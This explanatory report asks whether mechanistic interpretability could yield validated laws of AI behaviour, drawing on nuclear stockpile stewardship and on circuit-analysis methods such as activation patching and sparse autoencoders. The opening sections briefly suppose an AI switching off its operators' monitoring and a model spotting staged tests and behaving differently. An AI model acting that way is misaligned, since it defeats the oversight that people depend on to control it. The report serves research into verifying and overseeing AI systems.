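# Whether mechanistic interpretability could supply validated laws of AI behaviour

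## The question, and what physics does for nuclear weapons that are no longer exploded

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to try to recover the algorithms it runs. The critical regime is the set of situations in which a powerful AI system could do irreversible harm, for example because it controls a power grid or has found a way to switch off the monitoring its operators depend on. Nobody can safely put a system in such a situation to see what it does, so the people responsible for it need to predict its behaviour there before they can observe it. Part of the appeal of mechanistic interpretability is that it might help them do this.

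With ordinary testing, that prediction rests on an assumption. A developer tries the system in thousands of harmless situations, finds that it behaves well, and assumes that it will still behave well when the stakes and opportunities change. It may, but the tests don't show why the system behaved well, and without knowing why, it is hard to tell whether the results still apply.

This report asks whether the mechanisms that researchers recover from neural networks could serve as validated laws of AI behaviour. A validated law is a stated relation, with a known range and a known error, that people have tested where tests are possible and use to predict where tests are impossible. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have used such laws of physics since 1992 to judge warheads that they no longer explode.

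The question involves two extrapolations. The first is from familiar situations to a new one, where the model's weights stay fixed but the input is unlike anything anyone has tried. The second is from an existing model to a new one with different weights, and perhaps a different design and training, so a mechanism that researchers verified in the old model may be missing from the new one. Success at one extrapolation is poor evidence of success at the other. An explanation could hold for every input a model ever receives and still be useless for next year's model, and a mechanism could appear in every model a company builds but fail in all of them on the same strange input.

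### What is inside a network

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In the simplest design, layer $l$ computes

$$h_{l+1} = \sigma(W_l h_l + b_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the list of numbers that arrives at the layer, $W_l$ is a grid of multipliers, $b_l$ is a list of constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. Training sets them. An automatic procedure nudges all the weights by small amounts, over and over, so that the network's outputs on its training examples come closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes the weights by hand or decides what any one of them is for. A large language model, which is a network that continues text, has more elaborate layers that let the numbers for one word draw on the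 numbers for earlier words, and it may have many billions of weights. It is still arithmetic of this general sort.

After training, the weights stay fixed, but the lists $h_l$ change with every input. These lists, and the numbers in them, are called activations, and the network computes them internally as it processes an input. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something identifiable in the input or the task. This pattern is often a direction. For example, if a layer has a thousand activations, they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the network may represent that a text is in French by shifting the point along a particular direction $v$. The strength of the feature is then the projection $v \cdot h_l$, and individual activations need not mean anything on their own.

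A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Researchers look for circuits mainly by interfering with components and watching the output. A mechanism is the algorithm that a circuit carries out. Two models could carry out the same mechanism with different components, just as two calculators with different chips may both add by carrying digits from column to column. Only the mechanism could be a law, because a circuit consists of one particular network's parts.

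In-distribution inputs resemble a model's training data, or the inputs researchers used to build an explanation, while out-of-distribution inputs differ from them systematically. A sign in fog is out-of-distribution for a network that learned road signs from daylight photographs. The critical regime is likely to be out-of-distribution for most explanations, because if developers had plenty of realistic examples from it, they could also test in it.

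### How the laboratories assess a warhead

The United States set off its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*. President Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered testing to resume, but *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) reports that all U.S. tests since 1992 have been subcritical, meaning they involve no nuclear explosion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the warheads, reported an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 that used only chemical explosives.

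In a thermonuclear warhead, chemical explosive squeezes a plutonium core, the pit, until it undergoes fission. X-rays from this primary stage then set off a secondary stage, where fusion takes place. During the Cold War, the laboratories learned about this sequence by setting it off. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that the United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear explosive tests, about one a week at the height of the Cold War. Reis led the team that planned the programme to replace testing, called stockpile stewardship.

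Experts certified warheads by judgement even when they could explode them in tests, as Miller (2025) explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, and they still do. George Miller is a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design warheads, and was responsible for more than a dozen tests. By his account, engineers almost never exploded a stockpile weapon in anything like the way it would be used, and they never ran enough tests for statistics. The tests also gave little information. A warhead is "optically thick", meaning that radiation from the interior hardly gets out, so instruments outside could support an inference about total yield and a few other gross quantities but seldom showed why a device had worked. Designers had to work out the reasons from simulations and non-nuclear experiments.

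The simulation codes of that period could not predict a test as accurately as the military wanted, according to Raymond Juzaitis's 2003 overview for Los Alamos National Laboratory, the other design laboratory. Designers therefore adjusted numbers in the codes, nicknamed "knobs", until the output matched tests already done. They then used the adjusted codes to interpolate, and to some extent extrapolate, among designs close to those already tested. A knob compensates for whatever the code leaves out, so the output is right for the test it was fitted to, but the same setting may be wrong for the next device. Miller says that different tests within a single design family often needed different settings.

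Much of the work since 1992 has gone into replacing the codes' adjustable parameters with physics. Experimenters fire projectiles at small plates of plutonium to learn how the metal responds to shock. At a Los Alamos X-ray facility they implode full-scale mock-ups in which another material stands in for the fissile plutonium, and under the Nevada desert they implode real plutonium in quantities too small to explode. Each experiment reproduces only some of the conditions inside a detonation, and the code combines them. Miller reports that stewards have replaced adjustable parameters with models based on data, run on computers about ten million times as powerful as those of thirty years ago. Miller also reports that current codes can often match all the tests in a broad category of warheads without significant recalibration.

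His best example is the energy balance problem. When Livermore built its first two-dimensional codes for the flow of radiation and matter in the 1960s and applied them to test results, the explosions seemed to violate conservation of energy. Designers worked around the discrepancy for decades, but after testing stopped they could no longer check each new design against an explosion, and solving the problem became urgent. A combination of theory, better simulation and experiment eventually accounted for the missing energy. The details remain classified, so outsiders have to take the solution largely on trust. The case still shows what an explanation can add to a fit, because a tuned code could give a correct yield while misrepresenting where the energy went.

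The archive of old tests is the only check on the later stages of a detonation, which no permitted experiment reaches. It also holds more information than its makers could extract. Juzaitis mentions new measurements that, together with theory, changed by 30 per cent the accepted likelihood of a reaction that turns plutonium-239 into plutonium-238. With the better figure, analysts could reliably estimate an old explosion's fission yield from the ratio of plutonium isotopes it left, and they reanalysed tests on which the current stockpile depends.

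### Margins, and the error that nobody can calculate

The laboratories do their bookkeeping in a framework with the name quantification of margins and uncertainties. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed it in 2004, and Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, explain it with a petrol engine. Let $x$ be the energy of the spark and $R(x)$ the energy that the fuel releases. With a strong spark the fuel burns, and a slightly stronger one makes almost no difference. With a weak spark nothing happens. In between, $R$ drops so steeply that the usual estimate of an error, $\delta R \approx (\partial R/\partial x)\,\delta x$, stops working, since it treats the curve as nearly straight. JASON's term for the drop is a cliff, and for the whole pass-or-fail event a gate. If $x_0$ is the spark the engine normally delivers,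 $x_{th}$ the weakest spark that will do, and $U$ the uncertainty, the margin is

$$M = x_0 - U - x_{th}$$

How large $M$ should be depends on what $U$ means. If $U$ is a strict bound, any positive margin is enough. If it is the standard deviation of a bell curve, $M/U > 2$ places the cliff more than three standard deviations away, for better than 99.8 per cent assurance. If the curve has long tails, because something is occasionally broken, even that margin may be far too small. For the nuclear parts of a warhead, the archive contains too little data to determine the curve, so designers estimate it from simulation and judgement.

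A 90 per cent figure can also mean two different things. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* illustrates this with two imaginary stockpiles. In the first, manufacturing is loose, so nine devices in ten work and one fails. In the second, all devices are practically identical, and the designers are 90 per cent confident that every one works, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that every one fails. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent in the first stockpile but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second. Copies of an AI model are closer to the second stockpile, since they share every weight. If researchers are wrong about how the model decides what to do in an emergency, they are wrong about every copy, so having one copy supervise another gives less protection than the number of copies suggests.

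The hardest part of $U$ to estimate is what the review calls model error, the gap between the equations in the code and the laws of nature. The codes omit some physical processes, including some that designers know might matter and possibly others that nobody has thought of. Only comparison with experiment can measure the gap. Even when a code has agreed well with a hundred experiments, it is unclear how to judge whether the next problem is similar enough for the code to be as accurate. The National Academies committee concluded that such assessments depend heavily on expert judgement.

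Miller limits the method to modifications that are well grounded in past test data and leave sufficient margin. In 1974 he joined a group working outside those limits, designing a warhead stage with new concepts for which the design tools did not yet exist. The stage did not perform as anticipated, but a completely new design worked at nearly full yield after about four months. Even within the limits the physics is incomplete, since no single approach to simulation yet describes the entire archive. The National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, accepted in the summary of the same review that a new warhead could in principle be certified without explosions if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs, and asked the laboratories to find ways to quantify closeness. Extrapolating to a new AI model raises the same problem, and half a century of weapons physics had not produced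 a way to measure closeness.

Each year, after independent teams have repeated and challenged the analyses, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command separately tell the president whether they see a need for a nuclear test. JASON also proposed a crude measure of how far to trust the experts, which was to count the tests that surprised them, either by giving an unexpected yield or by exploding when no one expected it. From informal conversations, its members guessed that this had happened in about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because nobody had gone through the record and some of the tests were deliberately run where the outcome was uncertain. A field can calculate this rate only if it records its predictions and which of them failed.

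### The case for exploding one anyway

*The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, a September 2025 paper by Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, argues that more than thirty years without nuclear explosions have eroded the reliability of American weapons. Miller quotes it at length in order to answer it. Schneider writes that practically nothing goes into service without a test of the finished product, and he compares stewardship to fielding a new aircraft that has never flown. He also claims that certification has become "quasi-political" and that the laboratories have acquired vested interests in the programme. Finally, he argues that nobody has shown that the laboratories can predict how weapons would perform in their present, aged condition, and that nobody could show it without nuclear tests.

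Miller answers the aircraft comparison by saying that almost all modern aeroplanes fly as designed the first time, and that explosions never certified warheads in the way Schneider supposes. He answers the logical objection by saying that the laboratories regularly make such predictions by breaking the problem into parts. They can directly measure how high explosive ages and compare the internal structure of old and new material. For other parts, they run small experiments that stand for large ones. This is legitimate because the relevant equations are "manifestly scalable", so the theory specifies how a result at one size translates to another. They then compare the remaining uncertainty with the margin to failure.

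Miller wins the argument about what tests used to do, but it is less clear that he answers the logical objection. He grants that no one has exploded a stockpile weapon in its current aged state, so any prediction about the whole device, however good, is still inferred from its parts and its predecessors. He also helped found the programme he is defending, and most of its successes are secret. In his favour, he told Congress in 1992 that the laboratories were not ready for tighter limits on testing, and he has since changed his mind. He thinks overconfidence is the main risk at the laboratories today, and that a few demonstration explosions would make it worse because they would probably succeed.

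The two men also disagree about partial tests. Miller dismisses hydronuclear experiments as too expensive for what they reveal. In the American series, their nuclear yield never exceeded that of four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Schneider thinks even those have some value, but he puts more weight on explosions of hundreds of tons. He cites a 1995 JASON finding that a 500-ton limit would let designers study the ignition of the boost gas, a critical step toward the primary's full yield. A partial test is most useful when it reaches the step people are unsure about. Anyone who tests an AI system in a mild version of a dangerous situation also has to reach that step, but has less theory for identifying it.

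### Two expectations that failed

Plutonium is radioactive, and as it decays it fills with helium. When stewardship began, many experts expected the helium bubbles to merge into voids and make the metal swell, lowering its density and strength fairly quickly. Researchers examined old plutonium from the stockpile and made artificially aged samples by adding plutonium-238, which decays faster. The bubbles multiplied, but by 2016 no one had observed this void swelling. The bubbles appear to stop growing once the helium pressure inside them equals the yield strength of the surrounding metal. In October 2006 the laboratories estimated lifetimes of 85 years or more for most pits in the majority of weapon types. Reis and colleagues caution that in 2016 there were still no complete data on aged plutonium under the violent compression it undergoes in a weapon.

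Predictions about fusion ignition were wrong in the opposite direction. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires lasers to crush a capsule of fusion fuel until it ignites. While it was being planned, the best computer codes indicated that ignition was feasible at laboratory scale. In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences report described success as likely, although Miller has heard that its members privately put the odds at even. By 2016 the facility had still not achieved ignition. Sharper instruments and full three-dimensional simulations helped show that uneven laser drive, small imperfections in the capsule and a plastic support membrane 110 nanometres thick distorted the implosion much more than designers had appreciated. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022.

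Miller counts ignition as a vindication of the whole approach, and the researchers did eventually achieve it. But skilled people with good codes had also made a prediction that stayed wrong for many years. In both episodes the basic laws held, but the experts misjudged which effects would matter, whether a bubble would keep growing or a very thin membrane could spoil an implosion. They discovered their errors because they could cut open old plutonium and fire the laser again. In the critical regime an AI developer may get no second attempt, and the same kind of error, a small neglected effect that turns out to dominate, would go uncorrected until it did harm.

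### Known equations and unknown cases

In one respect AI researchers are much better placed than weapons designers, because they know a network's equations exactly. The equations are the program, so there is no model error in the sense of the National Academies review, meaning no gap between the code and the laws of nature. Running the network on an input shows exactly what it would do with that input, apart from rounding and the random draws a language model uses to pick its words. Anyone who holds the weights can also read every activation at every step, as often as they like, whereas weapons designers can observe much less because an exploding weapon is optically thick.

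One objection to seeking laws is that researchers could instead run the model on the dangerous inputs, with its outputs disconnected from the world, and read the answers.

The inputs are hard to obtain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts only twenty tokens long, and the inputs to a working AI system run to many thousands of tokens. No list could cover them, and nobody knows which belong to the critical regime. The input in a real crisis would also include whatever the system had recently read and done, along with the responses of people and other machines, and the network's equations contain none of this. A staged crisis will differ from a real one somewhere, and a capable model may detect the difference and respond to it. If the model does not exist yet, there are no weights to run.

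A weapons designer therefore knows the case to be predicted, a particular warhead detonating in a particular way, but is missing some of the physics, whereas an AI researcher has all of the network's equations but doesn't know which inputs it will receive. Exact equations don't make up for that by themselves. A complete record of how every molecule in a gas moves would not show that pressure rises with temperature. To learn that, somebody had to find a relation that holds across enormous numbers of different arrangements of molecules. A mechanism would similarly have to summarise what a network does across a whole class of inputs, including inputs that no one has written down.

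Stewardship also relies on records of more than 1,000 explosions of the kind it tries to predict. AI developers have no comparable records from the critical regime and can only hope never to acquire them. The closer parallel may be the Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, when Los Alamos had physics and laboratory measurements but no earlier test to compare with. Its scientists predicted a yield equivalent to between 5 and 13 kilotons of TNT. Juzaitis gives the measured yield as 17 kilotons and reasonably calls the prediction a testament to science, but the result was about 30 per cent above the upper limit of the predicted range. The scientists were able to discover this error by testing the bomb in a desert.

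### Five requirements

A mechanism has to meet five requirements to do for AI what physics does for the nuclear stockpile. A mechanism that met all but the fourth would still be useful for the one model in which researchers had found it.

1. The mechanism is the one the network actually runs. A knob could match a yield while the energy balance was wrong, and an explanation of a network could likewise match its outputs for the wrong reason.

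2. Its remainder has a bound. The remainder is the part of the model's computation or behaviour that the explanation does not account for, and it belongs in $U$. Someone has to be able to say how much the neglected part could change the outcome, since in a capsule of fusion fuel the neglected part included a membrane 110 nanometres thick.

3. It holds in new situations. Weapons scientists can often let a small experiment stand for a large one because their equations tell them how to scale the result. A mechanism needs some comparable reason to expect that what it does on in-distribution inputs it will also do on out-of-distribution ones, or at least a stated range beyond which no one should rely on it.

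4. It holds in new models. Here the stockpile offers a warning more than a method, given that the laboratories confine themselves to the neighbourhood of tested designs and have had trouble defining the neighbourhood. Successive AI models can differ in size, data and training all at once.

5. It yields predictions without anyone running the case itself. An explanation that only makes sense of a model's behaviour after the fact is no help with a situation that must not occur even once. The mechanism has to support a statement, made beforehand and specific enough to be wrong, about what the model will do there.

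## How a mechanism is found in a network and verified

Researchers test whether a network uses a proposed mechanism by changing the network's activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as the mechanism implies.

Researchers begin with a behaviour narrow enough to score automatically. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. For the input "The Colosseum is in", researchers can subtract the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome". This logit difference shifts even when a change inside the model is too small to alter the word it outputs.

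The researcher then needs a second prompt that differs from the first only in the fact of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs the Colosseum sentence with "The Louvre is in". Both are English sentences about where a landmark is, so any difference between the two runs relates to which landmark is named. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation would instead reveal the components that track language.

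In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a prompt about the Louvre's location and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a prompt about the Colosseum's location, replaces one component's activation with the saved one from the first run, and lets the rest of the network compute from there. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows where the information travels.

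Ablation is cruder than patching because it sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, which removes all the information the component carried, including that the sentence is in English. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the activation staying near its usual average. Patching instead uses an activation that the network produces for some input.

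Patching in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Suppose a component passes on a signal only when two earlier components, A and B, both have the right value. Putting a wrong value into either one breaks the behaviour, so patching wrong values into a good run finds both. Patching right values into a bad run one component at a time finds neither, because repairing A leaves B wrong. If the signal needs only one of the two, the results reverse, because repairing A is enough to restore the behaviour, while spoiling A has no effect as long as B still works.

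The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds the components that handle the two politicians, but not the ones that make the answer a country, because those play the same role in both prompts. They therefore recommend using prompts that differ narrowly when exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming. To confirm a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it at once and check that the behaviour survives. They must also state what the circuit computes and test that claim.

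### A network that adds by turning a dial

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got every training question right and nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent, although it could not have memorised their answers because it had never trained on them. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

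The algorithm resembles adding hours on a clock face, where going past twelve brings the hand round again. The network represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far the hand turns for each unit. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs, the network then adds them with the school identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

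and a matching one for the sine. Finally, for every candidate answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which equals 1, its maximum, when $c$ is correct.

With $k = 14$, one of the values this network uses, each unit turns the hand by 44.60 degrees. The number 50 lands at 70.09 degrees after several full turns, and 80 lands at 328.14. Their sum, 398.23 degrees, is one full turn plus 38.23, and 38.23 degrees is also where 17 lands. In sines and cosines, which are all the network has, the identity gives

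$$(0.341)(0.849) - (0.940)(-0.528) = 0.786$$

and 0.786 is the cosine of 38.23 degrees.

With a single dial, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The candidate 25 is eight units from the right answer, 17. On this dial, eight units make 356.8 degrees, almost a full turn, so 25 scores 0.998 and 17 scores 1. The network therefore uses five dials, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the second dial, 25 scores −0.990. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 would score about 1.4.

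Nanda and colleagues first suspected this algorithm because the weights that encode the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. They then examined the weights that turn the network's last internal activations into logits. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each dial, reproduced these weights with an error under 0.55 per cent of their size. A formula with one cosine term per dial accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits for all possible questions, which number more than 1.4 million.

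They then substituted the explanation for parts of the network. Of the 512 neurons, or individual units, in one layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single dial. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform considerably worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the activations that feed the logits made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

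Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues detect a change during training that test scores did not show. They removed the five frequencies from earlier versions of the network and found that it had begun to rely on them after roughly 1,400 passes, although its performance on unseen questions stayed poor until about 9,400. They knew which frequencies to look for because they had already taken the finished network apart, and they say they had no general theory that would have predicted when the test scores would jump.

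This comes close to the standard for a law because it includes a formula, a measured error and a reason why the method works for every pair of numbers. The evidence is much stronger because the researchers could check all 12,769 questions, leaving no input untested. But not every network uses this algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that other researchers, who named it the "clock", found networks that solve the same problem with a different algorithm, the "pizza".

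### Choosing between Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a real language model with 117 million weights. The model is given an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and should continue it with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. This test is lenient because it compares only two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which treats the right name as the expected next token, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model.

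To make the paired inputs, Wang and colleagues replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated and the sentence no longer had a single sensible answer. They concentrated on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, in 12 layers. The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a refined form of patching that changes what one component sends to another without disturbing the first component's other effects.

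The heads nearest the output copy a name into the prediction. Wang and colleagues call these name movers, and they checked the label separately by passing names through each head's weights. For name movers, the same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Earlier in the network, some heads detect that John has already appeared, and others use this signal to steer the name movers away from his name. Together, the heads carry out a short algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. A few heads make the right answer less likely, and the researchers could only guess why.

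Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, which should have destroyed the behaviour. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads had taken over the copying. In a normal run, most of these heads do something else or much less. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, which would favour spare capacity. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a later study in which backups replaced about 70 per cent of a lost component's contribution. Unless researchers check for backups, an ablation can make an important component look nearly irrelevant.

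The final circuit has 26 heads. With every other head fixed at its average activation, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it reproduced 87 per cent of the performance. A simpler circuit did better on this measure, coming within 0.1, even though it was known to be missing the backup and opposing heads.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for combinations that would make them differ found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore summarises the undamaged model adequately but does not include every part the model can use. The study also did not explain the layers between the attention layers, although the model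 could not do the task when all but the first of these were knocked out.

The explanation suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. They concede that a person could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. They also saw some heads respond to the second "Mary" in a way that their analysis didn't cover, so they could predict the direction of the effect from the mechanism but not its size.

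### Scoring a circuit

The 87 per cent figure compares the circuit with the full model and ignores what the model would score with no working circuit at all. Researchers now usually correct for this with a ratio that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for a public benchmark:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is performance on the task, usually a logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the fully corrupted baseline, the model with every component ablated or patched. Suppose the full model scores 4, the baseline −1 and the circuit 3. Then $f = (3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the full model. If the researchers left out a head that pushes the model away from the right answer, the circuit might score 5, and $f$ would be 1.2. The circuit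 would then do the task better than the full model but describe it less accurately, because it omits a head that affects the model's answer.

Because $m$ is an average over prompts, $f$ can also hide differences between them. A circuit that scores 6 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half has the same $f$, 0.8, as one that scores 3 on all of them.

Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and the ideal value of 1. The best possible score is zero, and circuits chosen at random score around 0.7. On the indirect-object task, several methods scored 0.03 or less for GPT-2 small and 0.01 or less for Llama-3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best score for Llama was 0.18.

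Patching each connection in turn becomes too slow as models grow, so most of these methods estimate the effect instead. They use the slope of the output with respect to an activation to predict what a replacement would do, which covers every connection in a few runs. To test these methods, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random ranking and 28 per cent for exact patching. Exact patching was run on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tested each connection separately, which can mislead when connections act together.

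Later in 2025, teams competed to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. One team discarded connections whose measured effect switched between positive and negative from sample to sample, and reached 0.01 for Llama on both the indirect-object task and arithmetic. The approach did not work as well on every behaviour. On multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, it scored 0.45 for Llama, worse than the 0.09 a simpler method had already reached.

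### Testing the algorithm

A circuit can have a high $f$ even if nobody knows what it computes. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. For the algorithm to be a faithful simplification of the network, each of its steps has to correspond to something in the network, and changing a step has to have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

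Mueller and colleagues illustrate interchange interventions with addition. If a model adds the way children learn to, it has an internal variable for "carry the one". The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 exceeds 9, and 0 for 30 + 47. Forcing the carry to 0 in the first sum gives 32 instead of 42. To test the hypothesis, the researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the features that they think hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. An answer of 32 supports the hypothesis. This differs from ordinary patching because the hypothesis determines the expected answer beforehand.

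Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output after matching interventions. For a base input $b$, a source input $s$ and a set $D$ of such pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm with its variable $X$ set to the value from $s$, $\mathcal{N}$ is the network with its features $\Pi$ set the same way, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *PLOT* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

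*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that received two true-or-false values and answered correctly in all four possible cases. A two-variable algorithm gave the same answers, but after matching interventions the two disagreed in 6 of 32 cases, so the measure gave an accuracy of 81.25 per cent. Testing the network's outputs on ordinary inputs could not have found the difference, because the four cases were the only possible inputs.

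Scores vary widely on language models. Mueller and colleagues searched each layer for features that would make a proposed algorithm match the model. With the method that did best overall, the carry variable reached 65 per cent at the best layer of Llama and 35 per cent at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B. On the easier science questions, the hypothesis was that Llama first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. The position variable reached 84 per cent and the letter variable 99 per cent. A score of 65 per cent could mean that Llama carries the one only some of the time, that it does something else that resembles carrying, or that the search missed the right features. Mueller and colleagues also excluded every question the model got wrong, so even a perfect score would not explain its mistakes.

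*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about a network by making changes that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 8 with its activation on 14 should leave the output unchanged (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). Causal scrubbing randomly makes all the replacements the hypothesis allows, throughout the network, and then measures how much performance remains. If the hypothesis omits something important, it will allow a replacement that reduces performance.

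This test is strict, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the complexity of the explanation, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially and each path needs its own partial run. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents a procedure that needs less computation. It goes through the connections one at a time and removes those whose loss makes little difference. This finds a candidate circuit, but someone still has to work out what the circuit computes. Passing either kind of test doesn't prove an explanation correct, since patching can also support a false one.

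### Features and graphs in larger models

In the adding network, most neurons contributed to only one dial each. But a neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the network represents more features than it has neurons. Researchers can therefore know that such a neuron matters without understanding much about why.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

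$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training minimises $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of $z$ multiplies one direction in activation space, and these directions form the dictionary. The activation for a sentence from a French contract might equal 3 times one direction plus 2 times another, plus a small error. If the first direction is active on French text generally and the second on legal text, researchers label them "French" and "legal". These labels are hypotheses, which researchers test by ablating, patching or steering the features.

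The method is attractive for models whose mechanisms nobody can guess, because no one has to specify the features in advance. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date its use on models with billions of weights to mid-2024. They also discuss its defects, including dictionary entries that are never active, duplicates, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. In *MIB*, features from published dictionaries for Gemma and Llama were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the variables of a known algorithm. For the position of the right answer in Gemma, neurons reached 80 per cent at the best layer and dictionary features reached 70. This is a poor result for the technique, although it concerns variables the researchers had already thought of, and finding unsuspected ones is harder.

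An attribution graph uses such features to trace how a model arrived at one particular output. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer by predicting its output from its input. They substitute these for the original layers to get a replacement model built out of features. For a single prompt, they keep the attention pattern (which tokens draw on which) from the original run and add a correction wherever the replacement deviates. They can then calculate the influence of one feature on another by multiplication and addition, so they do this for every pair, delete the weak links and draw the rest as a graph from the prompt to the output. Barez and colleagues list a 2025 study by Ameisen and colleagues, which used this approach, among those that have found circuits in large language models. To check a graph, researchers suppress or strengthen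 a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the links imply. The corrections represent computation that the features don't account for, which can be a large share of the total. Each graph describes only one prompt, so a general claim about a behaviour needs many graphs and some reason to think they show the same mechanism.

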